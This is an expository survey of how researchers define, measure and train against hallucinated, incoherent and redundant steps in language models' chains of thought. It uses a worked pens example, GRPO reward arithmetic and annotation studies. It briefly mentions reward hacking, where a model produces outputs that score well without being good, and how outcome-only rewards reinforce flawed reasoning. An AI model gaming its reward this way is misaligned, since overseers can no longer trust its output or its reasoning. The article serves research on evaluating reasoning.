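# Hallucinated and redundant steps in chain-of-thought reasoning: definitions, measurement and training remedies

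## Reasoning chains and the ways a step can fail

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before it gives its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained such chains by showing a model eight questions with the working written out. One question asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three. The example answer states that two cans of three make 6, and then that 5 + 6 = 11. Given those examples, the largest model they tried wrote its own working on new questions and set a record on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The gain disappeared when the model wrote a row of dots in place of the working, or wrote the working after the answer.

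A trace is the complete chain of reasoning for one question, and its segments are called steps. Researchers choose where a step ends. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) splits traces at line breaks. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) treats each numbered item as a step, because its prompt required numbering. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the finest division of the three and also splits sentences, so "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" counts as two steps. By that measure, the open model QwQ-32B averages about 456 steps on a competition mathematics problem.

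A small invented example shows the main kinds. The question is: "Three boxes hold 12 pens each and 4 pens are loose. How many pens?" The trace runs:

1. 3 × 12 = 36.
2. Pens must by law be sold by the dozen.
3. 36 is a multiple of 12, so no pens are loose.
4. Check: 12 + 12 + 12 = 36.
5. 36 + 4 = 40.

The answer and step 1 are right. Step 2 makes up a law that isn't in the question; a false, made-up or unsupported claim in the middle of a trace is called a process hallucination. Step 3 is invalid because 36 being divisible by 12 has no bearing on whether there are pens outside the boxes, and the question includes four loose pens. Step 4 is true but arguably redundant, since the trace already had 36, though a careful person might want the multiplication checked. Step 5 adds the four loose pens that step 3 ruled out, so the trace as a whole is incoherent. Researchers define these categories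 differently, but a teacher would reject this solution, while anyone who checked only the final answer would give it full marks.

### How models learn to write long chains

In 2022, reasoning chains were a few sentences long. Today's reasoning models write thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering, largely because laboratories train them with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which is still the standard example. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses it to teach the subject.

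DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model, without worked solutions, on mathematics, coding and logic questions with checkable answers. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to placing the reasoning between the prescribed tags. The content of the reasoning had no direct effect on the reward. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses grew steadily longer, although the reward had no term for length, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in passages where the model went back over its work.

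R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added example chains in a conversational style, a reward for keeping to one language, and a later round of training on human preferences. The language reward counts words in the chosen language, and the helpfulness score used in the preference training covers only the final summary, so neither measures whether a step is true.

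The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model produces a group of answers (16 in R1-Zero's case), and each answer receives an advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To keep training stable, the algorithm limits how much a single update can gain from shifting the model's probabilities and penalizes drift from a reference model. Suppose the model answers the pens question four times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

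| Trace | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 + 4 = 40 | 40 | 1 | +1 |
| The flawed five-step trace | 40 | 1 | +1 |
| Sound until a slip in the last addition | 41 | 0 | −1 |
| Leaves out the loose pens | 36 | 0 | −1 |

The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the flawed trace gets the same advantage as the sound one. When only the answer is scored, GRPO gives every token in a trace the same advantage, so the sentence about the law gets the same credit as 3 × 12 = 36. The third trace multiplies correctly, but training penalizes that step along with the rest of the trace.

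A trace's advantage also depends on the other traces in its group. If the flawed trace were the only one of the four to reach 40, the mean would fall to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43, and its advantage would rise to +1.73. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), another textbook, describes this as a general bias towards questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Some researchers propose dropping the division by the standard deviation, though this weakens the signal from rare successes. If all four answers were right, there would be nothing to compare, so *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. A lone lucky trace is therefore reinforced most strongly on a hard question, where the group may contain no sound trace that also reached the answer.

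### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

A training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is correct is an outcome reward. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, make the omission explicit in their notation. They define one indicator for a correct chain and another for a correct answer, and set the reward equal to the second. The same all-or-nothing reward appears in more recent work such as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). Its attraction is cost, since a program can compare two numbers for next to nothing. (Outcome reward may still favour sound reasoning on average, if sound chains reach right answers more often than unsound ones do.)

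A process reward goes to individual steps, so a person or a model has to assess each one. Uesato and colleagues paid people to find the first step with a major mistake in each trace. They labelled every step before it correct, and that step and everything after it incorrect. A process reward model is trained on labels like these to score each step of a new trace. For comparison, Uesato and colleagues also trained an outcome-supervised reward model, which scores every step too, but its training labels recorded only whether the trace's final answer was right.

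In the pens trace, all five outcome labels would be "correct". Under process labeling, only step 1 would be labeled "correct". Step 4 would be labeled "incorrect" like the other three, even though its sum is true, because each label covers all the steps so far.

GRPO also has a process version, described in *DeepSeekMath*, in which a process reward model scores each step. The algorithm normalises the scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the trace. This method can still fail to penalise a faulty step, because good steps after it raise its advantage. If the normalised scores for the five steps in the pens example are +1, −1, −1, +1 and +1, the invalid step 3 has an advantage of −1 + 1 + 1 = +1, and the made-up law in step 2 has an advantage of zero.

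DeepSeek decided against learned reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks, citing the resources needed to retrain them and the risk of reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without being good. It later trained a verifier for mathematical proofs, which usually have no final number to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes this verifier, which grades the argument itself. *PRO-Step* (2026), a study of models that answer questions from retrieved documents, gives evidence that the choice of signal matters. Flawed traces got into the preferred training examples at a rate of 19.8% when examples were selected by outcome alone, compared with 10.7% when a process reward model guided the selection.

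### How a flawed trace reaches the right answer

A wrong final answer proves that the reasoning went wrong somewhere, but a right answer doesn't prove that every step was sound. As Uesato and colleagues point out, bad traces are therefore easy to filter out when they end in a wrong answer but not when they end in the right one. A bad trace can reach the right answer in several ways.

The simplest failure is a false claim that the trace never uses. In the pens trace, 36 + 4 is still 40 without the law about dozens. Yeadon and colleagues found a real case among answers to very hard physics questions. A model was asked for the amplitude of a wave after it crosses a slab whose properties change over time, and it misdescribed the wave in a way that affected the phase but not the amplitude. Unused errors are common in long traces, where models try an approach and drop it. Lee and colleagues mapped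 how steps depend on one another and found that about four in five erroneous steps never connect to the final answer.

Errors can also cancel. A trace that calculated 3 × 12 as 35 and then counted 5 loose pens would also reach 40. In one of the physics traces, the model used the same wrong factor in two sums, but their product was correct because the factor squares to one. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives similar examples. In one, a solver finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the final answer is correct because the question asks for the absolute value. In another, a solver simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes and gets 1/4.

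A model can also repair a false step later in the trace. In one trace on quantum channels, the model asserted that a certain matrix had rank one. Several steps later it computed the matrix, found that it was the identity matrix, which has full rank, and went on to the correct bound. The "wait" habit that reinforcement learning encourages is useful for such repairs. Lee and colleagues counted about 19 mid-course checks per trace in reasoning models, compared with 6 checks of a finished answer. Where a mid-course check explicitly corrected an earlier step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% before the correction to 84% after it. Yeadon and colleagues still count a false step as an error even when the model fixes it later. Step 5 of the pens trace is not a repair, because it overrides step 3 without withdrawing it.

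It is harder to show that a model remembered an answer. Mang and colleagues use the term "miracle steps" for places where a muddled derivation produces the correct expression without justification. To see where such answers come from, they stopped a small model from writing any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, and for 63% of the problems with other kinds of flawed solutions that reached the right answer. They take this as a sign that the model had memorised answers during its original training. Memorisation may well be part of the explanation, but allowing 64 tries makes the test lenient. For a problem whose answer is 809, the list also contained 807, 808 and 810, which suggests estimation at least as much as memory.

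Finally, a wrong step can lead to a correct answer by luck. Part of one physics question asked whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a player fits a mute to the bridge. The model argued that the amplitude goes down, which is a different quantity, and answered "down". The frequency also falls, so the answer was correct. In another trace, the model had to count the eigenvalues below 14 in a spectrum. It wrongly treated two of them as identical when they are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

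Some of these routes are more worrying than others. A trace with an unused falsehood or a repaired slip can still contain a sound argument for its answer. Of the 24 right-answer traces in which Yeadon and colleagues found an error, only the violin and eigenvalue traces lacked a valid argument. A remembered or guessed answer may have no argument behind it, and the model may get the next question of the same type wrong. All of these routes receive the same outcome reward.

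### Two meanings of "faithful"

The word "faithful" has two meanings. In the first, context faithfulness, a step is faithful if it is supported, meaning that it appears in, or validly follows from, the question and any documents supplied. This is a quality of the text, and *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) scores traces for it alongside informativeness and grammar. In the second, a step is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) uses the word in this sense and examines whether a chain mentions a cue in the prompt that changed the model's answer. A step can be faithful in either sense without being faithful in the other. Step 4 of the pens trace is fully supported but may have played no part in producing 40, while the made-up law in step 2 may have influenced what came after it. Lee and colleagues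 compared the logical links in the text of a trace with causal links, which they measured by hiding one step from the model and recording how far the probabilities of a later step moved. The causal measure predicted the textual links no better than assuming that each step depends on its nearest neighbours.

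## Definitions of hallucinated, incoherent and redundant steps

Researchers have published several sets of labels for steps like those in the pens trace. The broader sets agree that step 1 (3 × 12 = 36) is fine and that steps 2 (the made-up law) and 3 (no loose pens) are wrong, though they name the faults differently. They differ on the check in step 4 and the addition in step 5. Most of the disagreement comes from whether a step is compared with the question, a reference solution, the other steps, or facts about the world.

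### Similarity to a reference solution

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, drew up an early general list . They read explanations written by GPT-3 and other models of the time and sorted the faults into nine types. Bad grammar, arithmetic mistakes and gaps in common knowledge (such as not knowing that ducks are birds) need little explanation. The other six are:

- **Factuality**: a detail doesn't match the question. The question says that Anakin caught ten fish, and the model writes that Locsin did.
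- **Hallucination**: the step adds information that the question doesn't supply and that is irrelevant or wrong.
- **Coherency**: steps contradict each other or don't form a connected story.
- **Missing step**: the trace lacks something it needs to reach the correct answer.
- **Redundancy**: the step contains information that the answer doesn't require, even if it is true.
- **Repetition**: the step paraphrases an earlier one.

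By these definitions, the law about dozens is a hallucination. Step 3 is a factuality error, because the question says that four pens are loose. Step 4 repeats step 1, and step 5 contradicts step 3. The law is arguably redundant too, since this definition of redundancy doesn't require the step to be true.

To score traces automatically, Golovneva and colleagues used text similarity. A model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings runs from −1 to 1. The alignment of a step with a text is then:

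alignment = (1 + the step's highest cosine similarity to any sentence in the text) / 2

Several scores follow from this, and in each of them a higher number is better:

- Hallucination = 1 − the largest value, over all steps, of (1 − alignment with the question) × (1 − alignment with the reference solution)
- Redundancy = the lowest alignment of any step with the reference solution
- Missing step = the lowest alignment of any reference step with the trace
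- Repetition = (1 − the highest cosine similarity between any step and an earlier one) / 2

Suppose the made-up law has an alignment of 0.7 with the question and 0.6 with the reference solution, and every other step aligns better. The hallucination score is 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88, and the redundancy score is 0.6. The same step determines both scores, so the formulas don't distinguish a false step from a true but irrelevant one. Multiplying the two factors in the hallucination formula means that a step using outside knowledge barely lowers the score if that knowledge also appears in the reference solution, because the second factor is then close to zero.

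Similarity is also a poor way to detect contradiction. Step 3 of the pens trace and the question are both about loose pens, so they may look similar even though they contradict each other. The suite therefore includes scores based on a separate model that estimates the probability that one sentence contradicts another. The self-consistency score is 1 minus the highest probability for any pair of steps.

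The similarity scores have two limitations. The redundancy and missing-step formulas need a reference solution, which a correct trace may match poorly if it takes another route. The cut-off between good and bad scores also varies by dataset. Golovneva and colleagues found that a threshold of about 0.95 would identify repetition in one set of science explanations but would flag nearly every chain in another set, including those they hadn't altered.

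### Probabilities of being correct and useful

Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, object to reference solutions because many routes can lead to the same answer. Their scorer, ReasonEval, is a language model with its output layer replaced so that it classifies each step instead of predicting the next word. It labels a step positive if it is correct and helps to solve the problem, neutral if it is correct but makes no progress, and negative if it is incorrect. The training data came from PRM800K, for which people had given the same three labels to about 800,000 steps of GPT-4's mathematics solutions.

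For each step the scorer gives three probabilities that add up to 1. Two scores follow:

- Validity = P(positive) + P(neutral)
- Redundancy = P(neutral)

A whole solution takes the lowest validity and the highest redundancy of any of its steps. Here is a shorter pens trace with invented probabilities:

| Step | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Validity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
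| Check: 12 + 12 + 12 = 36 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 36 + 4 = 40 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Whole trace | | | | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Xia and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 for validity and 0.15 for redundancy when they tested the scorer, so this trace would count as valid but redundant. Without the check, its redundancy would be 0.08 and it would count as valid and not redundant.

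The minimum makes sense for validity because one false step can ruin an argument, but it also penalizes long traces. An extra step can lower the minimum validity score but never raise it, and the reverse is true of the maximum redundancy score. Suppose the scorer wrongly puts 1% of sound steps below the validity threshold, independently of one another. A sound three-step trace would then pass 97% of the time, and a sound 100-step trace 37%. At 456 steps, the average that Lee and colleagues counted for QwQ-32B on competition problems, only about 1% of sound traces would pass. Real scoring errors are unlikely to be independent, and long traces have more steps that could be wrong, but comparing short and long traces by their worst step partly compares their lengths.

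Xia and colleagues also tried averaging. It was clearly worse than the minimum at picking out invalid solutions and slightly better than the maximum at picking out redundant ones. They kept the maximum anyway because they expected scorers to improve.

Which steps count as redundant or incorrect depends on the thresholds ReasonEval uses. With a redundancy threshold of 0.15, a step counts as redundant even if the scorer gives it an 80% chance of being useful and a 16% chance of being neutral. ReasonEval lowered the validity threshold to 0.25 when estimating how many right-answer solutions contain an incorrect step, so a step with a validity of 0.4 is wrong in one part of the paper and acceptable in another. It also treats restating the problem as redundant, though a teacher might well prefer solutions that do this. That choice raised the redundancy scores of one family of models that usually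 began by restating the problem.

### Catalogues of errors

A three-way label doesn't record what is wrong with a negative step. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, built a test for process reward models with nine categories. They took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o insert a particular kind of fault. The ninth category contains only correct solutions, several to a question, and tests whether a scorer leaves them alone. That leaves eight kinds of error, shown here with invented versions of the pens problem:

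| Error | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Steps that could go without affecting the correctness of the solution | "36 is an even number." |
| Circular logic | A detour that returns to an earlier step | "36 / 3 = 12, and three twelves are 36." |
| Counterfactual step | A statement that contradicts established truth | "A dozen is ten." |
| Contradiction | Two steps that conflict | "No pens are loose," then "add the 4 loose pens." |
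| Domain inconsistency | A rule that holds elsewhere but not here | "36 is 0 modulo 12, so the boxes add nothing." |
| Overconfidence | A false statement made with unwarranted certainty | "The boxes obviously hold 35 pens." |
| Missing condition | A necessary premise or condition left out | "The total is whatever the boxes hold." |
| Deception | A subtly altered statement that looks right | "Three boxes of 12 and 4 loose pens make 3 × (12 + 4)." |

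These categories overlap. Song and colleagues describe domain inconsistency and overconfidence as types of counterfactual step, and the calculation 3 × (12 + 4) could go under "deception" or "counterfactual". Each category corresponds to an instruction given to GPT-4o, and a reader who sees only the finished trace can't always tell which instruction was used.

Song and colleagues use "circular logic" to describe a trace that returns to a point it had already reached and then carries on to the right conclusion, which they write as A → C → A → B. They count this as a form of redundancy. The usual meaning is different: a circular argument assumes what it sets out to prove. Step 4 of the pens trace fits Song and colleagues' pattern because it goes from 36 to 12 + 12 + 12 and back to 36 before the final addition.

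*FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024) lists six types of hallucination in mathematical reasoning. Three are intrinsic, meaning a reader can detect them from the question or the model's own earlier text alone. A context inconsistency misstates something the user supplied. A logical inconsistency conflicts with an earlier step, as when the model writes that a week has seven days and then multiplies 24 hours by six. An instruction inconsistency is a failure to follow a request, such as giving 0.25 when the user asked for a fraction.

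The other three are extrinsic and need outside information or tools to check. They are calculation errors, factual inconsistencies (such as "the capital of Australia is Sydney") and fabrications, which are claims that nobody can verify (such as a population figure for Atlantis). Li and colleagues deliberately leave out redundancy and repetition. They group these with the grammatical errors in the earlier list and consider them all less useful for diagnosing faulty reasoning.

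Applied to the pens trace, the four sets of definitions give roughly these labels:

| Step | Golovneva and colleagues | Xia and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 3 × 12 = 36 | No error | Positive | No error | No error |
| 2. Law about dozens | Hallucination | Negative | Counterfactual | Factual inconsistency or fabrication |
| 3. No pens are loose | Factuality, coherency | Negative | Counterfactual, contradiction | Context inconsistency |
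| 4. Check of 36 | Repetition | Neutral | Circular logic | No error |
| 5. 36 + 4 = 40 | Coherency | Probably positive | Contradiction | Logical inconsistency |

Labelling contradictions one step at a time can flag the wrong step. Step 5 gets the question right but contradicts step 3, which got it wrong. Li and colleagues define a logical inconsistency as a conflict between the current step and previous ones, so step 5 gets the label because it comes later. It would be more natural to call the trace incoherent and mark step 3 as false.

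### Two narrower definitions

Some researchers use "hallucination" much more narrowly. In *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a "reasoning hallucination" as reasoning that is logically coherent but factually incorrect and leads to a persuasive but wrong conclusion. They worry about these traces because a detailed explanation can make a false claim more believable.

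The pens trace doesn't meet this definition, because it contradicts itself and because its answer is right. This trace would meet it: "Pens must by law be sold by the dozen. The 4 loose pens must therefore have come out of one of the boxes. The total is 36." Each step follows from the one before, and the answer is wrong because the law doesn't exist. The definition applies to whole traces and excludes every flawed trace with a right answer, so a rate of reasoning hallucination can't be compared with a rate of false steps.

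In practice the coherence requirement seems to be loose. Sun and colleagues examined short runs of steps from hallucinated traces, and GPT-4o rated neighbouring steps as less consistent with each other than in truthful traces. They chose these runs because of a jump in a measure of the reasoning model's internal activity, so the runs may not be typical, but many of the traces they studied were probably less coherent than the definition suggests.

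Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, define a "context-sensitive factual hallucination" as a factual error that a model makes in the middle of a trace although it has the relevant knowledge. To test for that knowledge, they ask the model about the same fact without the preceding steps. In their procedure, a stronger model does the following:

1. It checks the final answer. If the answer is right, it labels the trace correct and stops.
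2. If the answer is wrong, it finds the earliest sentence that threw the reasoning off.
3. It decides whether that sentence conflicts with the question or earlier steps (a context conflict) or is a factual error.
4. It rewrites a factual error as a standalone question, and the original model answers it. A wrong answer means a knowledge gap. A right answer means a context-sensitive hallucination.

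"Fact" here includes arithmetic and algebra. In one example, a small model lists the divisors of 220 correctly but adds them up to 304 instead of 284.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, answered 66.3% of 2,500 questions correctly. Context-sensitive hallucinations made up 22.8% of all cases, context conflicts 7.1% and knowledge gaps 3.8%. Hu and colleagues report that nearly 70% of the hallucinated cases were context-sensitive. A second judge produced the same order but different figures (21.0%, 10.2% and 4.4%), which lowers that share to 59%. Both shares apply only to traces with wrong answers. The procedure would label the pens trace correct at the first stage and never check the law about dozens.

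The context also probably didn't cause all of these errors. If a model got one addition in fifty wrong at random, regardless of context, it would be right 98% of the time when asked again without the context, so almost all its errors would count as context-sensitive. A fairer test would also have the model redo the step several times with the context in place, and compare the error rates.

Hu and colleagues have separate evidence that distracting text in a question causes errors. When they added irrelevant conditions to grade-school problems, the same model's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1%. This result doesn't show how many of the errors in ordinary traces have that cause. The safest reading of the 59–70% figure is that most of the errors were not due to missing knowledge.

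### Hard cases

Long traces contain many steps that don't fit neatly into any of these definitions. A common example is a false claim that the model later corrects: "3 × 12 = 35. Wait, it's 36. 36 + 4 = 40." ReasonEval should give the first statement a low validity score, and the correction can't raise the trace's score because that score is the minimum across all steps.

Measures of contradiction penalize self-correction even more, because the correction itself creates the contradiction. The steps in the earlier trace whose two errors cancel (35 + 5 = 40) agree with one another, so that trace could get a better self-consistency score from Golovneva and colleagues' metric than the one in which the model corrected its own mistake. None of the definitions of contradiction makes an exception for a claim that the model has openly taken back, and they should. With that exception, the original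 claim would still count as a false step, but the trace would no longer count as incoherent.

A model doesn't always improve its reasoning when it withdraws an earlier claim. Sun and colleagues describe steps in which a model "corrects" something that was already right, and later steps that return to an earlier mistake. A label for corrections would therefore have to record whether the new claim is true.

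An idea that the model tries and then drops raises a different problem, as an example from Song and colleagues shows. The question asks for the product of 1 + cos(π/8), 1 + cos(3π/8), 1 + cos(5π/8) and 1 + cos(7π/8). By step 6, the model has correctly reduced this to sin²(π/8) × sin²(3π/8). From step 8, it applies a formula for the sum of two sines, which doesn't help with a product. It abandons the formula at step 14 and states the correct answer, 1/8, at step 15 without deriving it.

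The benchmark marks all of steps 8 to 15 as wrong. But the formula in step 9 is a true identity, and steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly. The first false calculation is in step 12, which uses the sine and cosine of angles twice as large as the ones in step 11. Step 14, which says that the detour doesn't help, is true as well. Under the definitions of Xia and colleagues, steps 9 to 11 would be neutral, while Li and colleagues would have no label for them and would call step 12 a calculation error. So the number of wrong steps in this trace could be eight or as few as two, depending on whether "wrong" means false or part of a failed attempt. (Labelling everything after the first mistake as incorrect, as Uesato and colleagues did, would produce another count.)

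Step 15 also makes a true claim without proving it. It isn't a fabrication, because anyone can check that the product is 1/8. Song and colleagues could count the leap as a missing condition, since that category includes logical gaps. Golovneva and colleagues describe a missing step as one that would lead to the correct answer if added, which doesn't fit a trace that already has the correct answer. Yet their formula would probably penalise the gap, because the reference solution would contain a derivation with no match in the trace. Xia and colleagues require a valid step to contain no mistake in calculation or logic, and it is unclear whether an unexplained leap is a mistake in logic.

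A step can be true without being supported. "The total is a multiple of 8" is true in the pens problem, but it would have no support as the opening line of a trace. A claim that nobody can check is a different case. An unproved mathematical conjecture might be true, but a trace that states it as fact comes close to what Li and colleagues call fabrication.

Checks that find no error, like step 4 of the pens trace, are perhaps the hardest steps to classify. Song and colleagues call a step redundant if removing it leaves the solution correct, and every such check meets that test. (The cutting experiments covered later instead test whether the model still reaches the answer when its trace is cut short.) But a model can't predict which checks will find no error. If it gets one multiplication in twenty wrong and its checks are reliable, nineteen checks in twenty will look redundant afterwards and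 the other will prevent a wrong answer. Whether a check was worth making depends on how likely a mistake was and how much computation the check took, and none of these definitions includes either factor.

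## Annotation studies of how often right answers rest on flawed steps

Published estimates of how often a right answer comes with flawed reasoning range from 3.5% to 84%. They vary partly because studies use different models and questions, and partly because researchers disagree about what makes a trace flawed. One recent figure, 49.5%, is also calculated as a percentage of flawed traces rather than of right answers. All the studies in this section label traces as the models wrote them, without inserting errors or removing steps.

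### Counting from the first false step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics looked for the first mistake in each solution, as in the study by Uesato and colleagues. They stopped there because the steps after an error are hard to judge. If a model finds x = 2 when x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still give wrong values.

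Among solutions with the right answer, the share containing an error rose with problem difficulty. It was 3.5% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and 18.8% on the harder competition problems of MATH. It reached 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, which both include Olympiad problems.

Those models are now two years old. In September 2026, Yeadon and colleagues published a similar study of three models that were at the frontier when the traces were collected: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions, many of which current systems still fail. The researchers kept physics questions that had no images and one exact answer, which makes guessing harder, and dropped those that needed only recall. They examined 99 questions closely and judged that the official answer to 16 of them was wrong or made no physical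 sense. After further exclusions and corrections, they had 79 questions with one trace per model for each, or 237 traces.

The prompt specified a complete solution with one logical operation per numbered step, so the traces are explanations written for a reader. They are probably tidier than the long working a reasoning model produces while solving a problem.

Annotators had to find the earliest numbered step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the relevant physics or mathematics, or the trace's own earlier reasoning. The rule has some consequences that aren't obvious:

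- A false step counts even if the model never uses it or repairs it later.
- Trying an approach and dropping it isn't an error, but a false claim made along the way is.
- A plausible claim without support isn't an error, and neither is a missing derivation.
- An irrelevant statement is an error only if it is false.

The instructions to annotators include a boundary case in which a body falls from height R, but step 2 of the trace gives the height as 2R, and step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the final number. The annotator should mark step 2, the first false step. Yeadon and colleagues didn't ask which mistake determined the final number, because they expected people to judge that less reliably. In the pens trace, the first false step would also be step 2.

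Of the 237 traces, 154 reached the right answer, and 24 of those (15.6%) contained a false step. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 11% to 22% if the traces are independent.

Most of these errors did no harm to the argument. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 traces by the part the error played:

- In eight, the model made the error while exploring an approach or explicitly repaired it, as with the matrix that it first said had rank one.
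- In seven, the error was in a side claim that the answer didn't need, such as the description of the wave's phase.
- In seven, the error was numerical or algebraic but left the requested result unchanged, like the extra factor that squared to one.
- In two, the violin and eigenvalue traces, the error broke the argument for the answer.

Of the 154 right answers, 15.6% came with a false step, but only two (1.3%) depended on one. Two traces are too few to estimate a rate, and Yeadon and colleagues present them only as illustrations. Still, the percentages differ enough that any report of "flawed reasoning behind right answers" should specify whether it counts all right answers with a false step or only those that depend on one.

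Lee and colleagues found something similar in longer traces, though they counted steps instead of traces. About four in five erroneous steps never connected to a final answer, while 6.0% fed into a right answer and 14.4% into a wrong one. So roughly three in ten of the errors that a final answer drew on still led to a right answer.

These figures rely on a model to identify which steps use which others. On the hand-annotated traces, the best model scored 0.65 out of 1 for finding and classifying these links. A missed link would make an error that the trace did use look unused, so the true share of unused errors could be lower than four in five.

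### How far the annotators agreed

Deciding whether a trace contains an error is easier than deciding where it is. Yeadon and colleagues ran a pilot in which six annotators independently labelled the same 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether the final answer was right 93% of the time, and on whether the trace contained an error 86% of the time. They placed the error at exactly the same step 43% of the time, or 64% if neighbouring steps count as a match. The largest source of disagreement was how to treat exploratory reasoning.

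The pilot also asked annotators to rate coherence and identify the type of error. They gave the same coherence rating in 92% of judgements, so the rating carried almost no information, and two error types covered 75% of judgements. Yeadon and colleagues dropped both questions. This suggests that the detailed catalogues of errors in the previous section may be of limited use, at least for physics solutions of this kind.

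For the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces. Separately, two language models labelled all 237 through debate. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a label, GPT-5.5 challenged it and Claude replied. Claude gave its final verdict after receiving a label that GPT-5.5 had produced independently. The lead author combined the two sets of labels and settled disagreements without knowing whether the physicists or the models had proposed each label.

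The physicists and the models disagreed about whether there was an error in about 36 traces, roughly a fifth of those both had labelled. That is more than the 24 flawed traces with right answers in the final count. The lead author decided the label for 16 of those 24, so a stricter or more lenient judge could have moved the 15.6% figure by several points.

Knowing the right answer may also make people read less critically. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that their labels drew on the reference answers, which could have hidden subtle errors in traces that ended correctly. Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators reference solutions too, after finding that even people with doctoral-level training hesitated without them. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a plan to reduce this bias. Two annotators would read each of 2,400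 responses with the final answer masked, and only then judge whether the answer follows from the reasoning. (The plan uses a 10% rate of silent failures to choose the sample size. That rate is an assumption, not a finding.)

Discarding disputed solutions may have made the published rates too low. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, gave it the same label, and they discarded about 30% of solutions. Annotators agreed less often on flawed solutions. In the Omni-MATH set, the first three annotators agreed on 80% of the clean solutions that were kept but only 48% of the flawed ones, so the discarded solutions probably included many with debatable errors.

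*Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems* (Golladay and Bani Yaghoub, 2025) graded 90 answers from three models and found no flawed reasoning behind the roughly 50 that were right. At the rate in the physics study, about eight of those would have had an error. The result is weak evidence because the graders may have had no way to record such a case. The paper's list of four possible outcomes includes "incorrect final answer with correct reasoning" twice and omits a correct answer with incorrect reasoning.

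### Checking steps against documents

Many questions have no calculation to check because the model must reason from documents. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) built a collection of traces for this setting and labelled each step for context faithfulness, which requires every new claim to rest on the documents alone.

By this standard, a true statement can be unfaithful. One question asks for the main international airport of the city where a footballer's team has its headquarters. The model wrote that the player's club is in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, and correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda. The step counts as unfaithful because none of the passages mentions that Bromma is in Stockholm, though this is true. It would pass under the first-false-step rule. The stricter standard is reasonable here because the prompt told the models not to use outside information, but it measures both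 adherence to the documents and the quality of the reasoning.

Pham and colleagues used two sets of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and two sets of logic questions from American graduate admission tests and the Chinese civil service exam. They removed more than half of the exam questions because the right answer depended on something outside the passage, such as a new fact that would weaken an argument. Ten models then wrote about 160,000 traces.

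The researchers sorted the errors into eight categories, four for each kind of question:

| Category | Questions | What the step does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed reasoning | Exam | Inverts a logical or causal relationship | A group must be united to have influence, so being unable to unite is "necessary" for influence |
| Wrong argument reading | Exam | Mistakes what the passage claims | Napoleon belonged to the alliance that fought against him |
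| Rule violation | Exam | Breaks a stated condition | Berto goes to Canada, though the passage rules this out |
| Overreaching claim | Exam | Concludes more than the premises support | "Almost all" advances becomes "every" advance |
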